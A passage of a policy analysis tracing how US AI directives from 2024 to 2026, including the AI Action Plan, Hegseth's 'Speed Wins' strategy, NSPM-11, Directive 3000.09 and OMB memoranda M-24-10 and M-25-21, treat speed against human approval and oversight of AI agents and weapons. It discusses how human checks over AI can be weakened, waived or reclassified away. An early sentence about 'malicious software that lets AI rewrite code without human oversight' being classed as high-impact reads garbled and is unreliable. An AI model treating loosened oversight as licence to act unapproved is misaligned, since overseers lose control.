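The White House required agencies to follow minimum practices before using high-impact AI. They had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and take steps against automation bias. They also had to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of AI-based decisions or actions, with clear human accountability. Because of the "and/or", one agency could comply by having an officer approve each decision, and another by having an officer watch a dashboard.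 The White House classified malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight, in ways that risk unintended behavior, as high-impact, not prohibited, so an agency could deploy it if it followed the practices.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following the practice would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", among other grounds. This ground probably gave officials their best chance of using decision speed to override a human check, since they could argue that review made a system too slow for its job. The officer had to give reasons in writing and inform the department head and the national security adviser within three days, and departments had to publish the number of waivers every year. The framework left autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09.

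Breaking Defense (2024) read many of the precautions as protection for human rights and others as attempts to keep people in control of AI and accountable for what it does. That reading is fair but incomplete, because "in control" can describe both a person who must decide an asylum case, which is human authorization, and a person who only checks a system at intervals, which is not.

### "Global dominance" in the AI Action Plan

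The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". The first sentence of its introduction places the country in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan applies the word "dominance" to AI or technology six times, counting President Trump's opening quotation. The 2024 memorandum does not use the word or call the competition a race.

In *Joint Vision 2020*, full spectrum dominance meant winning wars and controlling dangerous situations. The AI Action Plan describes a different sort of dominance. It argues that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's technical standards and gain both economic and military benefits.

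The introduction to the 2025 AI Action Plan compares AI with the space race and says that the United States must win this race as it won that one. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had rejected the comparison four years earlier. The plan's own goals have no single end point, since they include exporting American AI, setting standards and keeping a lead.

The White House plan does not contain the phrases "decision advantage", "decision superiority" or "machine speed". The word "speed" occurs twice, once about building data centers and power plants "with the speed that is required" and once about changes in the labor market. Anyone repeating this search needs a complete copy, because AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) omits the introduction, which contains four of the six uses of "dominance".

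For civilian life, the AI Action Plan calls for faster adoption of AI. It argues that good AI tools already exist but that large, established organizations, such as those in health care, are adopting them too slowly. It proposes a federal effort to create a "try-first" culture across American industry, including "regulatory sandboxes" where companies can deploy and test AI quickly if they share their results.

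"Try first" is about when to start using AI and doesn't address who approves what the system does. But it puts the steps in a different order from the 2024 framework, under which national security agencies had to assess high-impact AI before using it. A company that takes the slogan literally might switch an agent on and work out afterwards which of its actions need approval. The White House also blamed slow adoption partly on "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". If that is right, a clear rule about when a person must approve an agent's actions could speed up adoption, because a cautious hospital would know what it had to do.

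The same passage on adoption contains the plan's closest link between civilian use of AI and military competition. The first two of its four recommendations cover sandboxes and standards for fields such as health care, energy and agriculture. The third is for the Department of Defense and the director of national intelligence to compare how far American, competing and hostile national security establishments have adopted AI, and the fourth is to gather more intelligence on foreign AI projects. The comparison covers only security agencies, though a reader could take the list to mean that hospitals and armies belong to one contest. The White House did not propose measuring how quickly hospitals in rival countries let AI act without approval.

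In civilian government, the plan promotes AI for "slow and often manual internal processes". This wording bears more directly on human approval, because a manual process often includes a person's check. A benefits office could follow the recommendation by replacing its paper forms, with or without keeping the official who approves each claim. The stated aim is a more efficient and responsive government, and the passage does not mention foreign rivals, so it is better evidence of an administrative motive than of a military one.

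For the armed forces, the White House recommended that the Pentagon list the workflows it most wants to automate, which can include operational work as well as office work. Once a workflow is successfully automated, the department "should strive" to move to the AI version permanently and "as quickly as practicable". This recommendation concerns the speed of adoption, but it could also affect authorization. For example, an office might use software to read travel receipts and have a clerk approve each payment. Making the automated version permanent also makes the clerk's approval permanent if that version includes it. If the approval is dropped, the office will eventually lose the people who know how to do the check, and it will be difficult to restore. The recommendation does not specify which steps a successful automation should retain.

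Another passage cites military need as a reason for caution. The White House noted that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, so its behavior is hard to predict. This makes advanced AI difficult to use in defense or anywhere else that lives are at stake. The White House proposed research into interpretability (finding out how a model arrives at its outputs), control (keeping a system within limits) and robustness against attempts to trick it. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency would lead the program together with two civilian bodies.

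A military reason can support tighter control of AI, and methods from the program could also make civilian agents safer. But it would be a stretch to call this an argument for human approval, because a commander who can predict what a system will do has less reason to check each action, and successful research could be used to justify removing people. The passage can be read as supporting or weakening the case for human approval, depending largely on whether approval is meant to catch unpredictable errors or to ensure that a person answers for the decision.

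The 2025 AI Action Plan does not call for human oversight. The word "human" appears in it twice, in "human flourishing" and in the title of a council of personnel officials. The plan promises that AI will complement Americans' work and not replace it, but that promise is about jobs. The omission does not repeal oversight rules that exist elsewhere. The plan is a list of recommendations for the whole economy, while the 2024 framework was a rulebook for agencies handling national security, and the Office of Management and Budget set oversight duties for civilian agencies separately.

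### Supporters and critics

Supporters mostly praised the plan for removing obstacles. In a White House collection of endorsements, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, praised its "clear" mission to win the race and to speed up the development and use of AI. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, welcomed its support for infrastructure, faster permits and workforce training. These are commercial benefits that companies would want even without military interest in AI.

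Marco Rubio, who signed the plan as national security adviser, called winning the AI race "non-negotiable" in a White House (2025) press release, citing prosperity, economic security and national security. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, likewise read the policy as treating AI dominance as a foundation of American security. If that reading is right, the plan comes close to securitization, because it treats an ordinary economic goal as one the nation must achieve. But the plan recommends fairly ordinary measures, such as permits, grants, training and procurement, and Rubio did not say that people should stop approving what AI systems do.

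McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* lists "emphasis on speed" among its main takeaways for clients, meaning the removal of regulations that slow AI development and faster permitting. It also describes the plan's goals as nonbinding. The law firm's clients include companies that build and use AI, so this is some evidence that businesses in 2025 understood the plan's call for speed as a promise of less regulation and faster construction, with no mention of combat.

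Critics of the 2021 commission had objected to the race itself. The Nation wrote that the commission's report reinforced an existing belief among senior policymakers of both parties, and that high government circles were reading it closely and admiringly while the national press largely ignored it. If so, the report may have exerted its influence by confirming what officials already thought, which would leave little trace in later documents. Klare warned of the danger of escalation, which the commission itself had acknowledged. Both objections concern war and rivalry with China and do not address whether a company's software should wait for a manager's approval.

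### Comparing the terms

The table sorts the main phrases by what they refer to in context.

| Document | Phrase | What it refers to | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Joint Vision 2020* | "decision superiority" | Deciding better, and acting before an opponent can react | Decision speed |
| | "full spectrum dominance" | Defeating any adversary and controlling any situation | Dominance |
| | "human in the loop" | The people whose decision making planners should study | Human control, but no rule |
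| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | "algorithm against algorithm" | Future warfare | Decision speed, by implication |
| | "race for AI supremacy" | Competition between countries | Dominance |
| Department of Defense strategy, 2023 | "better decisions faster" | Leaders at every level | Decision speed |
| | "the speed of relevance" | Taking up and delivering new technology | Adoption speed |
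| | "humans and machines will work together" | Using AI responsibly and effectively | Human control, but no rule |
| White House memorandum, 2024 | "responsible speed" | The government's use of AI for national security | Adoption speed |
| | "decisive edge" | Past inventions such as radar | Dominance |
| | "responsible human chain of command and control" | Accountability in military operations | Human oversight |
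| White House framework, 2024 | a human "in the loop" | Critical steps in nuclear decisions | Human control, as a binding rule |
| White House plan, 2025 | "global dominance" | Having the largest AI ecosystem and setting standards | Dominance |
| | "try-first" | Industry's readiness to use AI | Adoption speed |
| | "as quickly as practicable" | Making automated defense workflows permanent | Adoption speed |
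| | "with the speed that is required" | Building data centers and power supply | Neither kind |

The phrases about decision speed all come from the Pentagon or a national security commission. In the two presidential documents, speed refers to adopting AI or building its infrastructure. This fits the confinement claim, which predicts that civilian texts will at most urge faster adoption. The classification involves judgment. "Algorithm against algorithm" contains no word for speed, and someone could reasonably class "as quickly as practicable" under human control because a permanent change is hard to reverse.

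A program that only counted phrases would treat "human in the loop" as the same in 2000 and 2024, and would miss its change from a topic of discussion to a rule.

### Looking for influence in the texts

The military vocabulary is older than the plan, so it cannot have come from the plan, but there is little evidence that the plan drew on military sources. Its 30 footnotes cite sources such as executive orders, statutes and budget office memoranda, never military doctrine or the National Security Commission's report. The strongest link is Rubio, who signed the plan as national security adviser. It would be surprising if his staff had never heard the military case for speed, but that would not show that the plan copied it.

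The absence of a military phrase from a policy text is weak evidence against military influence, because people can pass on an idea without its vocabulary. A speechwriter could easily turn "we must decide faster than our opponent" into "we must innovate faster than our competitors." The AI Action Plan does call for innovating faster than competitors, but commercial rivalry would explain the same wording, and the plan also quotes Vice President Vance's complaint that heavy regulation would favor established companies. The wording doesn't show whether the idea came from generals, investors or competition with China.

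Drafts and meeting records would help more than the published plan, which would read the same whether a sentence about human approval was deleted or never proposed. If an early draft had asked civilian agencies to keep a person's approval, and someone had deleted that sentence with a note about China, that would be strong evidence for the erosion claim.

The texts also provide no evidence of how readers acted on them. That would require observing how people use agents, or running an experiment that varies what people read.

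A national security rulebook and an economic strategy also serve different purposes, so differences between them do not necessarily show that policy changed over time. The 2024 memorandum and its 2026 replacement make a better comparison because they are successive versions of the same instrument, addressed to the same agencies. If the replacement lacks a safeguard that the memorandum contained, an official chose to leave it out.

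## The 2026 US defense and national security directives

Two documents set American policy on military AI in 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon on 9 January, and on 5 June President Trump signed NSPM-11, which replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum. Hegseth argued for speed far more bluntly than the White House did in NSPM-11 or the AI Action Plan.

### "Speed wins"

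The Department of War (2026) strategy is a six-page memorandum from Hegseth to the Pentagon's senior leaders. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth argued roughly as follows:

1. Military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future.
2. Whoever learns and deploys fastest wins such a race.
3. Therefore "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

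Hegseth's conclusion depends on the size of both risks, but he estimated neither. Suppose a new model would save a supply office 2,000 hours of work a month, and the office would lose 4,000 hours of savings by waiting two months to test it. If there is a 5% chance of a flaw that would take 20,000 hours to put right, testing saves only 1,000 hours on average, so the office should skip it. But if the flaw would make the same model mistake a hospital for a barracks, few officers would accept a 5% chance of that to gain two months, and Hegseth's ranking of the risks is the same for both cases.

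"Imperfect alignment" is also ambiguous. AI researchers use "alignment" for how well a system's behavior matches what people intend. If Hegseth meant that, he was asking officers to tolerate AI that sometimes does what nobody wanted, which could be a reason to check its actions more often. Officials often use the word for agreement between offices, in which case he was telling officers not to wait until every office agreed. The surrounding sentences, about learning speed and adoption rates, fit either reading.

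Most of the strategy concerns the speed of AI adoption. Hegseth ordered monthly figures on "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time", and only operational cycle-time might include how fast a unit makes decisions. The word "human" appears once in the strategy, in the phrase "human flourishing", which Hegseth quoted from an executive order.

That order, Executive Order 14179, sets American dominance in AI as national policy, and Hegseth cited it as the basis for the strategy. He described his own instructions as "aligned with America's AI Action Plan" and cited the plan again when discussing cooperation with allies. The documented influence here therefore runs from a strategy for the whole economy to the military. Hegseth also credited the private sector with fueling the race and said "we must bring" the AI industry's competition between small teams into the department. This fits Schwarz's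 view that technology companies now set the pace for the armed forces.

### New models in 30 days and a board that can waive rules

Hegseth told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to make arrangements with suppliers so that the department could deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. He made this ability a primary criterion for buying models. The order does not require every unit to install every new model.

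The target is far from current practice. Officials must certify that software is secure enough before it can run on a government network. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says certification can take 12 to 18 months. Jordan Kane is a fellow at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and Hamza Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety. They cite a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers in which nobody reported a certification in under six months.

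Kane and Chaudhry want faster certification, which checks whether software endangers the network, but they would not relax evaluation, which checks whether it does what its vendor promises. For example, a payment agent could easily pass a security review and still pay the wrong supplier.

Replacing models rapidly could also weaken human authorization, even if the requirement for it remains. An officer who has approved one model's proposals for six months has learned where that model tends to go wrong. A new model may go wrong in different ways, making the officer's experience a poor guide. Kane and Chaudhry expect some operators to defer too much to fluent recommendations, and others to stop using systems whose failures nobody has studied.

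Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. He listed testing, certification, contracting and hiring among the areas with "blockers", and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". This comes close to securitization in Floyd's sense, since Hegseth identified a threat, changed the department's conduct and used the threat to justify the change. But he did so inside a defense ministry, where talk of war is common.

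In the unclassified text of the strategy, Hegseth did not require the board to give written reasons for its waivers or publish their number, both of which Biden's framework had required. The strategy also has a classified annex.

Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of these barriers long overdue and do not oppose the board, but they fault the department for not building the staff, computing capacity and tests that should have accompanied the removal. The Nation (2026) was harsher in April, predicting that the haste would "almost certainly" produce flawed weapons and reduced accountability. There is little public evidence for or against this forecast because so few results from the strategy have been published.

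### Agents for battle and for the office

Hegseth named seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each under a single leader who reports progress every month. Three of them bear directly on AI agents and on staff who do office work:

- Agent Network develops agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".
- Enterprise Agents is to produce a "playbook" for building and deploying agents quickly and securely in the department's office work.
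- GenAI.mil puts leading commercial models in the hands of three million civilian and military personnel.

The military argument for decision speed applies most naturally to Agent Network, because an enemy is also planning and moving. But campaign planning can take weeks, while a kill chain may take minutes, and Hegseth did not say which steps an agent could take without approval. The descriptions of Enterprise Agents and GenAI.mil do not mention approval either, so an agent would satisfy the strategy whether it drafted a travel claim for a clerk to sign or paid the claim itself.

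The projects' first demonstrations were due within six months, by 9 July. On 18 August, Kane and Chaudhry reported that the department had missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. Kane and Chaudhry had expected the demonstrations to show whether the strategy had produced usable capability or had only put systems in the field faster. Because of the delay, outsiders also cannot yet see how much human approval the new agents require.

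### NSPM-11 and its four pillars

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. He then set out four pillars for the agencies that handle national security:

- **Adoption:** agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models available to staff "without delay".
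- **Adaptation:** agencies should start from commercial or open-source products, fit them to the mission and share them with one another.
- **Assurance:** agencies must make sure that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", that it operates lawfully, and that no supplier can switch it off.
- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for this.

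The adoption pillar does not specify a number of days. The 30-day figure for deployment comes from Hegseth's January strategy, although Kane and Chaudhry attribute a one-month mandate to NSPM-11.

The White House defined "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives. It defined a system as "controllable" if people can watch how it runs and what results, and can correct it when necessary. Neither definition requires human approval. An agent that pays a supplier $40,000 while a manager watches is controllable if the manager can then stop it, even if the money has gone. NSPM-11 therefore requires what militaries call "on the loop" human oversight, and lets agencies decide whether a person must authorize an action beforehand.

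The chain-of-command language concerns who is accountable for the result. The White House defined the chain as the properly designated succession of people who exercise authority, direction and control. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a White House fact sheet released the same day, traces the chain from the American people through the president to the warfighter. A general in that chain can be accountable for many actions that nobody approved individually.

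The accountability clause is also narrow. Commanders must ensure that "these obligations are met", and the obligations in that paragraph concern speech, bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It does not mention strikes on the wrong target, which other law and military policy cover, so the gap matters mainly to anyone who wants to treat the clause as a general rule of human control.

The word "human" appears only once in NSPM-11, in a complaint that competitors deploy AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The White House thus treated human oversight as something that separates the United States from its rivals. Chatham House had raised the possibility that governments would use ethics this way, as an advantage in the race.

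Analysts disagree about whether the assurance pillar will work. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, who handled autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon under Biden, assessed NSPM-11 separately for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen reads NSPM-11 as requiring both speed and safeguards rather than trading one for the other. On this reading, the government depends on models it did not build, so it must test them before deployment, monitor them in use and be able to cut them off. Nguyen adds that the standard is only as good as the means to verify it.

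Kane and Chaudhry doubt that those means exist. They object that the White House named no office to carry out assurance and directed no money to it. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office has taken on the job in practice, but it lost staff this year. Hegseth cut the staff of the department's operational testing office by about half in May 2025, and that office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. NSPM-11 requires the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to submit standard testing methods within 120 days, so their objection is strongest on the question of who will run the tests. If nobody runs them, speed will be the only part of Nguyen's joint requirement that is met.

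### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

NSPM-11 rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which takes in the framework that had contained the detailed rules.

| Subject | 2024 memorandum and framework | NSPM-11 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case for speed | Rivals may overtake the United States, which would harm security and human rights | Rivals are deploying AI while bureaucracy has slowed American adoption | Kept, with a new culprit |
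| Prohibited uses | A detailed list, including removing humans from critical nuclear steps and letting AI decide asylum cases | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance | Mostly dropped |
| High-impact uses | Risk assessment, realistic testing, operator training, and human consideration or oversight | No such category, but an order to write a governance policy within 90 days | Dropped, possibly to return |
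| Automation bias | Agencies must take steps against it | Not mentioned, though staff must learn AI's limitations | Weakened |
| Accountability | A "responsible human chain of command and control" | An "unbroken chain of command and accountability" | Kept, without "human" |
| Control of systems | Mainly through minimum practices for high-impact AI | Defined standards of steerability and controllability | Added |
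| Testing of advanced models | A civilian standards body and classified tests by security agencies | Standard methods from defense and intelligence leaders, and a test range | Moved in-house |
| Autonomous weapons | Left to Directive 3000.09 | Update within 90 days and review every year | Added |
| Classified annex | Yes | Due within 90 days | Kept |

NSPM-11 omits the list of prohibited uses, including the asylum and nuclear rules. This omission is the largest loss for human authorization. Agencies may still follow those rules under other policies, but the presidential guidance that imposed them is no longer in effect.

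EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) centers its criticism on this. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group in Washington, argues that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to civil liberties because it does not tell agencies how to protect them. It also objects that the wording refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the Constitution also protects noncitizens. The criticism of the missing framework is fair but incomplete, because EPIC does not discuss the order to write a new governance policy, and that policy could restore some of what the White House removed.

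Horowitz sees "more continuity than change" behind the rhetoric, since experts from both parties have long argued that humans must remain responsible for military AI. He has doubts about implementation because, in his view, the administration has shown little respect for limits on executive power. Small Wars Journal, an online military journal, notes that the White House kept the language of human accountability but removed several layers of pre-deployment review.

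EPIC and Horowitz are partly addressing different things. The principle that a person is responsible survived, but many of the procedures that required a person to look at a system's output did not. An official who must answer for a decision has a reason to check it, but a busy official may still not do so, and the old framework did not rely entirely on the official's sense of responsibility.

OODA Loop, a security news site named after Boyd's cycle, defends the memorandum more wholeheartedly in *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge*. The article argues that critics miss the memorandum's emphasis on secure systems, incident response and human accountability. The memorandum does cover security at length, but it mostly addresses protecting AI from attackers and failures. Even a perfectly secure agent can take an action that its owner would have refused.

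### The autonomous weapons directive

Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In early December, the 2023 version still appeared to be the latest public one, though the department may have finished a revision without releasing it.

In that version, the Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that the weapon will stay within the time and area the commanders intended. If it cannot, it must stop the attack or request more input from the operator.

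Senior officials therefore authorize the type of weapon long before it fires, but nobody has to authorize each target. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, shows that even officers get this wrong. In 2021 a colonel in charge of drone defenses said that Pentagon policy required a human to authorize the engagement. CSIS wrote that he was "simply wrong" about the original 2012 directive. The 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon also allows engagement without that approval.

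The misunderstanding persists. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, quotes a Pentagon official as saying in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is true only if being "in the loop" includes switching the weapon on and supervising it. Anyone who took the statement literally would overestimate how much human approval the department requires, and might then see a revision as a greater retreat than it was.

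The directive already allows for speed. An operator-supervised weapon is exempt from the senior review if it defends a base, ship or vehicle with people aboard against a sudden or massed attack and targets objects, not people. This exemption is close to the missile defense case. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for other weapons in cases of "urgent military need". The department relaxed its rules for a narrow set of emergencies, whereas Hegseth's strategy treats speed as decisive almost everywhere.

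How the two documents fit together is unclear. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so on a literal reading the Barrier Removal Board could waive parts of it. But the directive has its own waiver procedure, and Hegseth did not explain which would prevail. The Senate's defense bill would settle part of the question by writing some of the directive's testing rules into law, so the board could not waive them. NOTUS reported in June, before the bill had reached the Senate floor, that it would also bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

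The order to revise the directive calls for AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities". It does not require Hegseth to keep or remove the phrase about human judgment. A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to warn against a rushed update. His argument was largely military. He said an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, which might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June.

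Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology might be out of date within six months and had to account for what adversaries were doing. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was fairly relaxed about an update because he expects the military to want reliable weapons. All three positions are compatible with yearly revisions, but they differ on how much harm a bad revision could do before the next one.

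The Pentagon has meanwhile pressed ahead with autonomy. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programs under one headquarters. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability. The officials in charge wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation they want, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Vincent does not mention a revised weapons directive.

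Keeping the directive unchanged would not guarantee that practice stays the same. A congressional watchdog's report in October found that Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, NPR).

### How far the directives reach

Directive 3000.09 has the narrowest reach because it covers only weapons. The Department of Defense expressly excluded cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and any autonomous system that is not a weapon. An agent that pays a defense contractor's invoices falls outside the directive, and software that only recommends targets may too. The department handles such tools separately. In August, for example, its chief information officer signed guidance on AI-assisted software development, according to *Pentagon sets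 procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

NSPM-11 applies more broadly, covering the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses "national security systems" or "otherwise serve[s] a national security role". National security systems are, broadly, the government's classified and military computer systems, some of which belong to civilian departments. The White House sent *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a companion document on these systems, to the secretaries of agriculture, labor and education, among others. An Agriculture Department office that studies classified threats to the food supply could therefore come under NSPM-11.

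The same department's farm loan office would normally not be covered, because the White House kept a separate category of "non-national security systems" with its own rules. The phrase about a national security role is loose enough that an ambitious official could interpret it broadly, but applying it to farm loans would be conspicuous.

The White House also told the drafters of the new governance policy to make it as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, the budget office's rules for AI in civilian agencies. Biden gave a similar instruction in 2024, so presidents of both parties have now pointed to civilian rules as a model for national security. If the drafters follow the instruction closely, civilian safeguards could slow the military's use of AI. Under the erosion claim, military policy would instead weaken civilian safeguards, but NSPM-11 contains no order to loosen approval in civilian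 agencies.

Hegseth's strategy binds only the Pentagon, but much of the work it covers resembles civilian office work. The three million people who are to use GenAI.mil include accountants, personnel clerks and lawyers, and Enterprise Agents is meant for their kind of work. Hegseth justified speed in that work by the same race he invoked for weapons, although no enemy is competing with the department at tasks such as processing travel claims. Within the department, the military argument for speed has therefore already been extended from combat to office work.

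This spread does not yet amount to a loss of human authorization, because the strategy tells offices to adopt agents quickly but does not tell clerks to stop approving payments. The Enterprise Agents playbook would be much better evidence. If it let agents spend money without approval and cited the race as the reason, the military argument would have weakened human authorization in work that any company also does. If it still required a clerk to approve each payment, "speed wins" would have led offices to adopt agents sooner without reducing the clerk's authority.

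## Legal requirements for human oversight of civilian AI

A US agency that handles farm loans or disability benefits gets its AI rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises spending and management across the executive branch. OMB issued memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024, under President Biden, and replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025, under President Trump. Both presidents pointed to the civilian rules as a model for national security policy. OMB could still have weakened those rules for military reasons, and comparing the two memoranda is one way to check.

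### Two memoranda on human oversight

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) covered AI that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. It required agencies to examine each such use and identify any decisions or actions that the AI was not allowed to take without additional human oversight, intervention and accountability. The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025) combined these uses into a single category, high-impact AI, and dropped the requirement to identify such decisions. Agencies must now ensure human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases".

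Suppose a benefits office uses AI to assess disability claims and refuses 2,000 claims a month. Under M-24-10, the office had to decide in advance whether the AI could refuse a claim without further human involvement, and might have required an official to sign every refusal. Under M-25-21, the office could keep that requirement or argue that checking 100 refusals a month is suitable oversight. If 3% of the refusals are wrong, 60 people a month lose money they are owed. An official who checks 100 refusals at random will find about three of them, and the other 57 people will have to appeal.

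M-24-10 required an agency to consider whether any of its AI's decisions needed human authorization, though the agency could conclude that none did. M-25-21 dropped this requirement.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions AI may not take alone | Agencies must identify them | No such duty, but oversight must be "suitable" |
| Fail-safe to limit harm | Required where a person cannot step in immediately | Expected for all high-impact AI, but only when practicable and consistent with existing practice |
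| Operator training | Must deal with problems such as automation bias | Still required, without the reference to automation bias |
| Human review of how the system is doing | At least once a year and after major changes | Periodically, where feasible |
| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Available where practicable, with exceptions such as fraud detection | Not among the minimum practices |
| Appeal to a person | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
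| Pilot programs | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer |

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, considers the two memoranda similar in their elements but finds the newer model more flexible and agency-driven. The rules on testing and appeals did change little. The flexibility matters more for human authorization, because an agency in a hurry can now choose a weaker form of oversight without first identifying which decisions need a person.

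The waiver rules barely changed between the two memoranda. Under both, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system if following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days.

The phrase about an unacceptable impediment appeared in this civilian rule seven months before it appeared in Biden's national security framework. A reader who saw it only in the framework and in M-25-21 could easily conclude that civilian officials had copied it from the military.

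### The reasons OMB gave

M-25-21 opens with Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed in January 2025 to advance American "global AI dominance". According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025), the order directed OMB to revise M-24-10 to fit that policy. This documents a link between the language of international competition and a civilian rule that requires less of human overseers.

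OMB did not, however, explain how dropping the duty to identify reserved decisions would help the United States dominate AI. Its reasons for the memorandum as a whole were mostly administrative: better value for taxpayers, better public services and less bureaucracy. When the White House (2025) announced the new policies, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The overview of M-25-21 lists national security among several goals but names no rival or threat.

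The references to speed in OMB memorandum M-25-21 are about how quickly agencies adopt AI. OMB wanted "timely deployment" and told agencies to let lower-level officials accept an AI system's risks so that "swift action is possible".

M-25-21 came nine months before Hegseth's "Speed Wins" strategy and 14 months before NSPM-11, so neither can have caused M-25-21, which rules out one version of the erosion claim. The civilian rules also lost their reference to automation bias before the national security rules did. Older military arguments could have influenced the executive order, but the order also served technology companies that wanted fewer rules, and the two influences cannot be told apart from its text.

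### Compliance by agencies

M-24-10 gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt its safeguards. OMB replaced the memo four months after that deadline and gave agencies another year, until 3 April 2026, to document compliance with the new safeguards. FedScoop, a news site about federal technology, found in 2025 that agencies' plans differed in how they would identify high-impact AI and how closely they would follow the risk practices.

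After the April 2026 deadline, the site contacted 28 agencies for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The results were mixed:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies, and had withdrawn four others from deployment.
- The Department of Labor reported full compliance but counted only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.
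- NASA said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, though its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.
- The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, which released them from the requirements.
- The departments of Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no update and did not respond.

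These reports show whether an agency filled in its forms, but they are weak evidence of how much its staff check. An agency could also comply fully without anyone approving individual decisions.

Waivers were rare, and the only one FedScoop described was for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that was not classed as high-impact. Agencies could avoid the requirements more easily by deciding that a system was not high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent compilation of the 2025 federal inventory, lists 445 high-impact systems and another 110 that fell into a presumed high-impact category but that agencies ruled out. Many of those rulings may be correct, but their number makes classification far more important in practice than waivers.

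### When human review becomes a reason for fewer safeguards

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal workforce, encouraged this approach in August 2026. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), OPM advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. Its argument was roughly this:

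1. AI is high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a decision.
2. If an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the AI's work, that review supplies the justification for the decision.
3. The output is then generally not a principal basis, so the agency need not follow the minimum practices for high-impact AI.

OPM added that human oversight alone does not exempt a system. OMB had also written that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The argument therefore depends on the second step, and on whether officials actually review the material independently.

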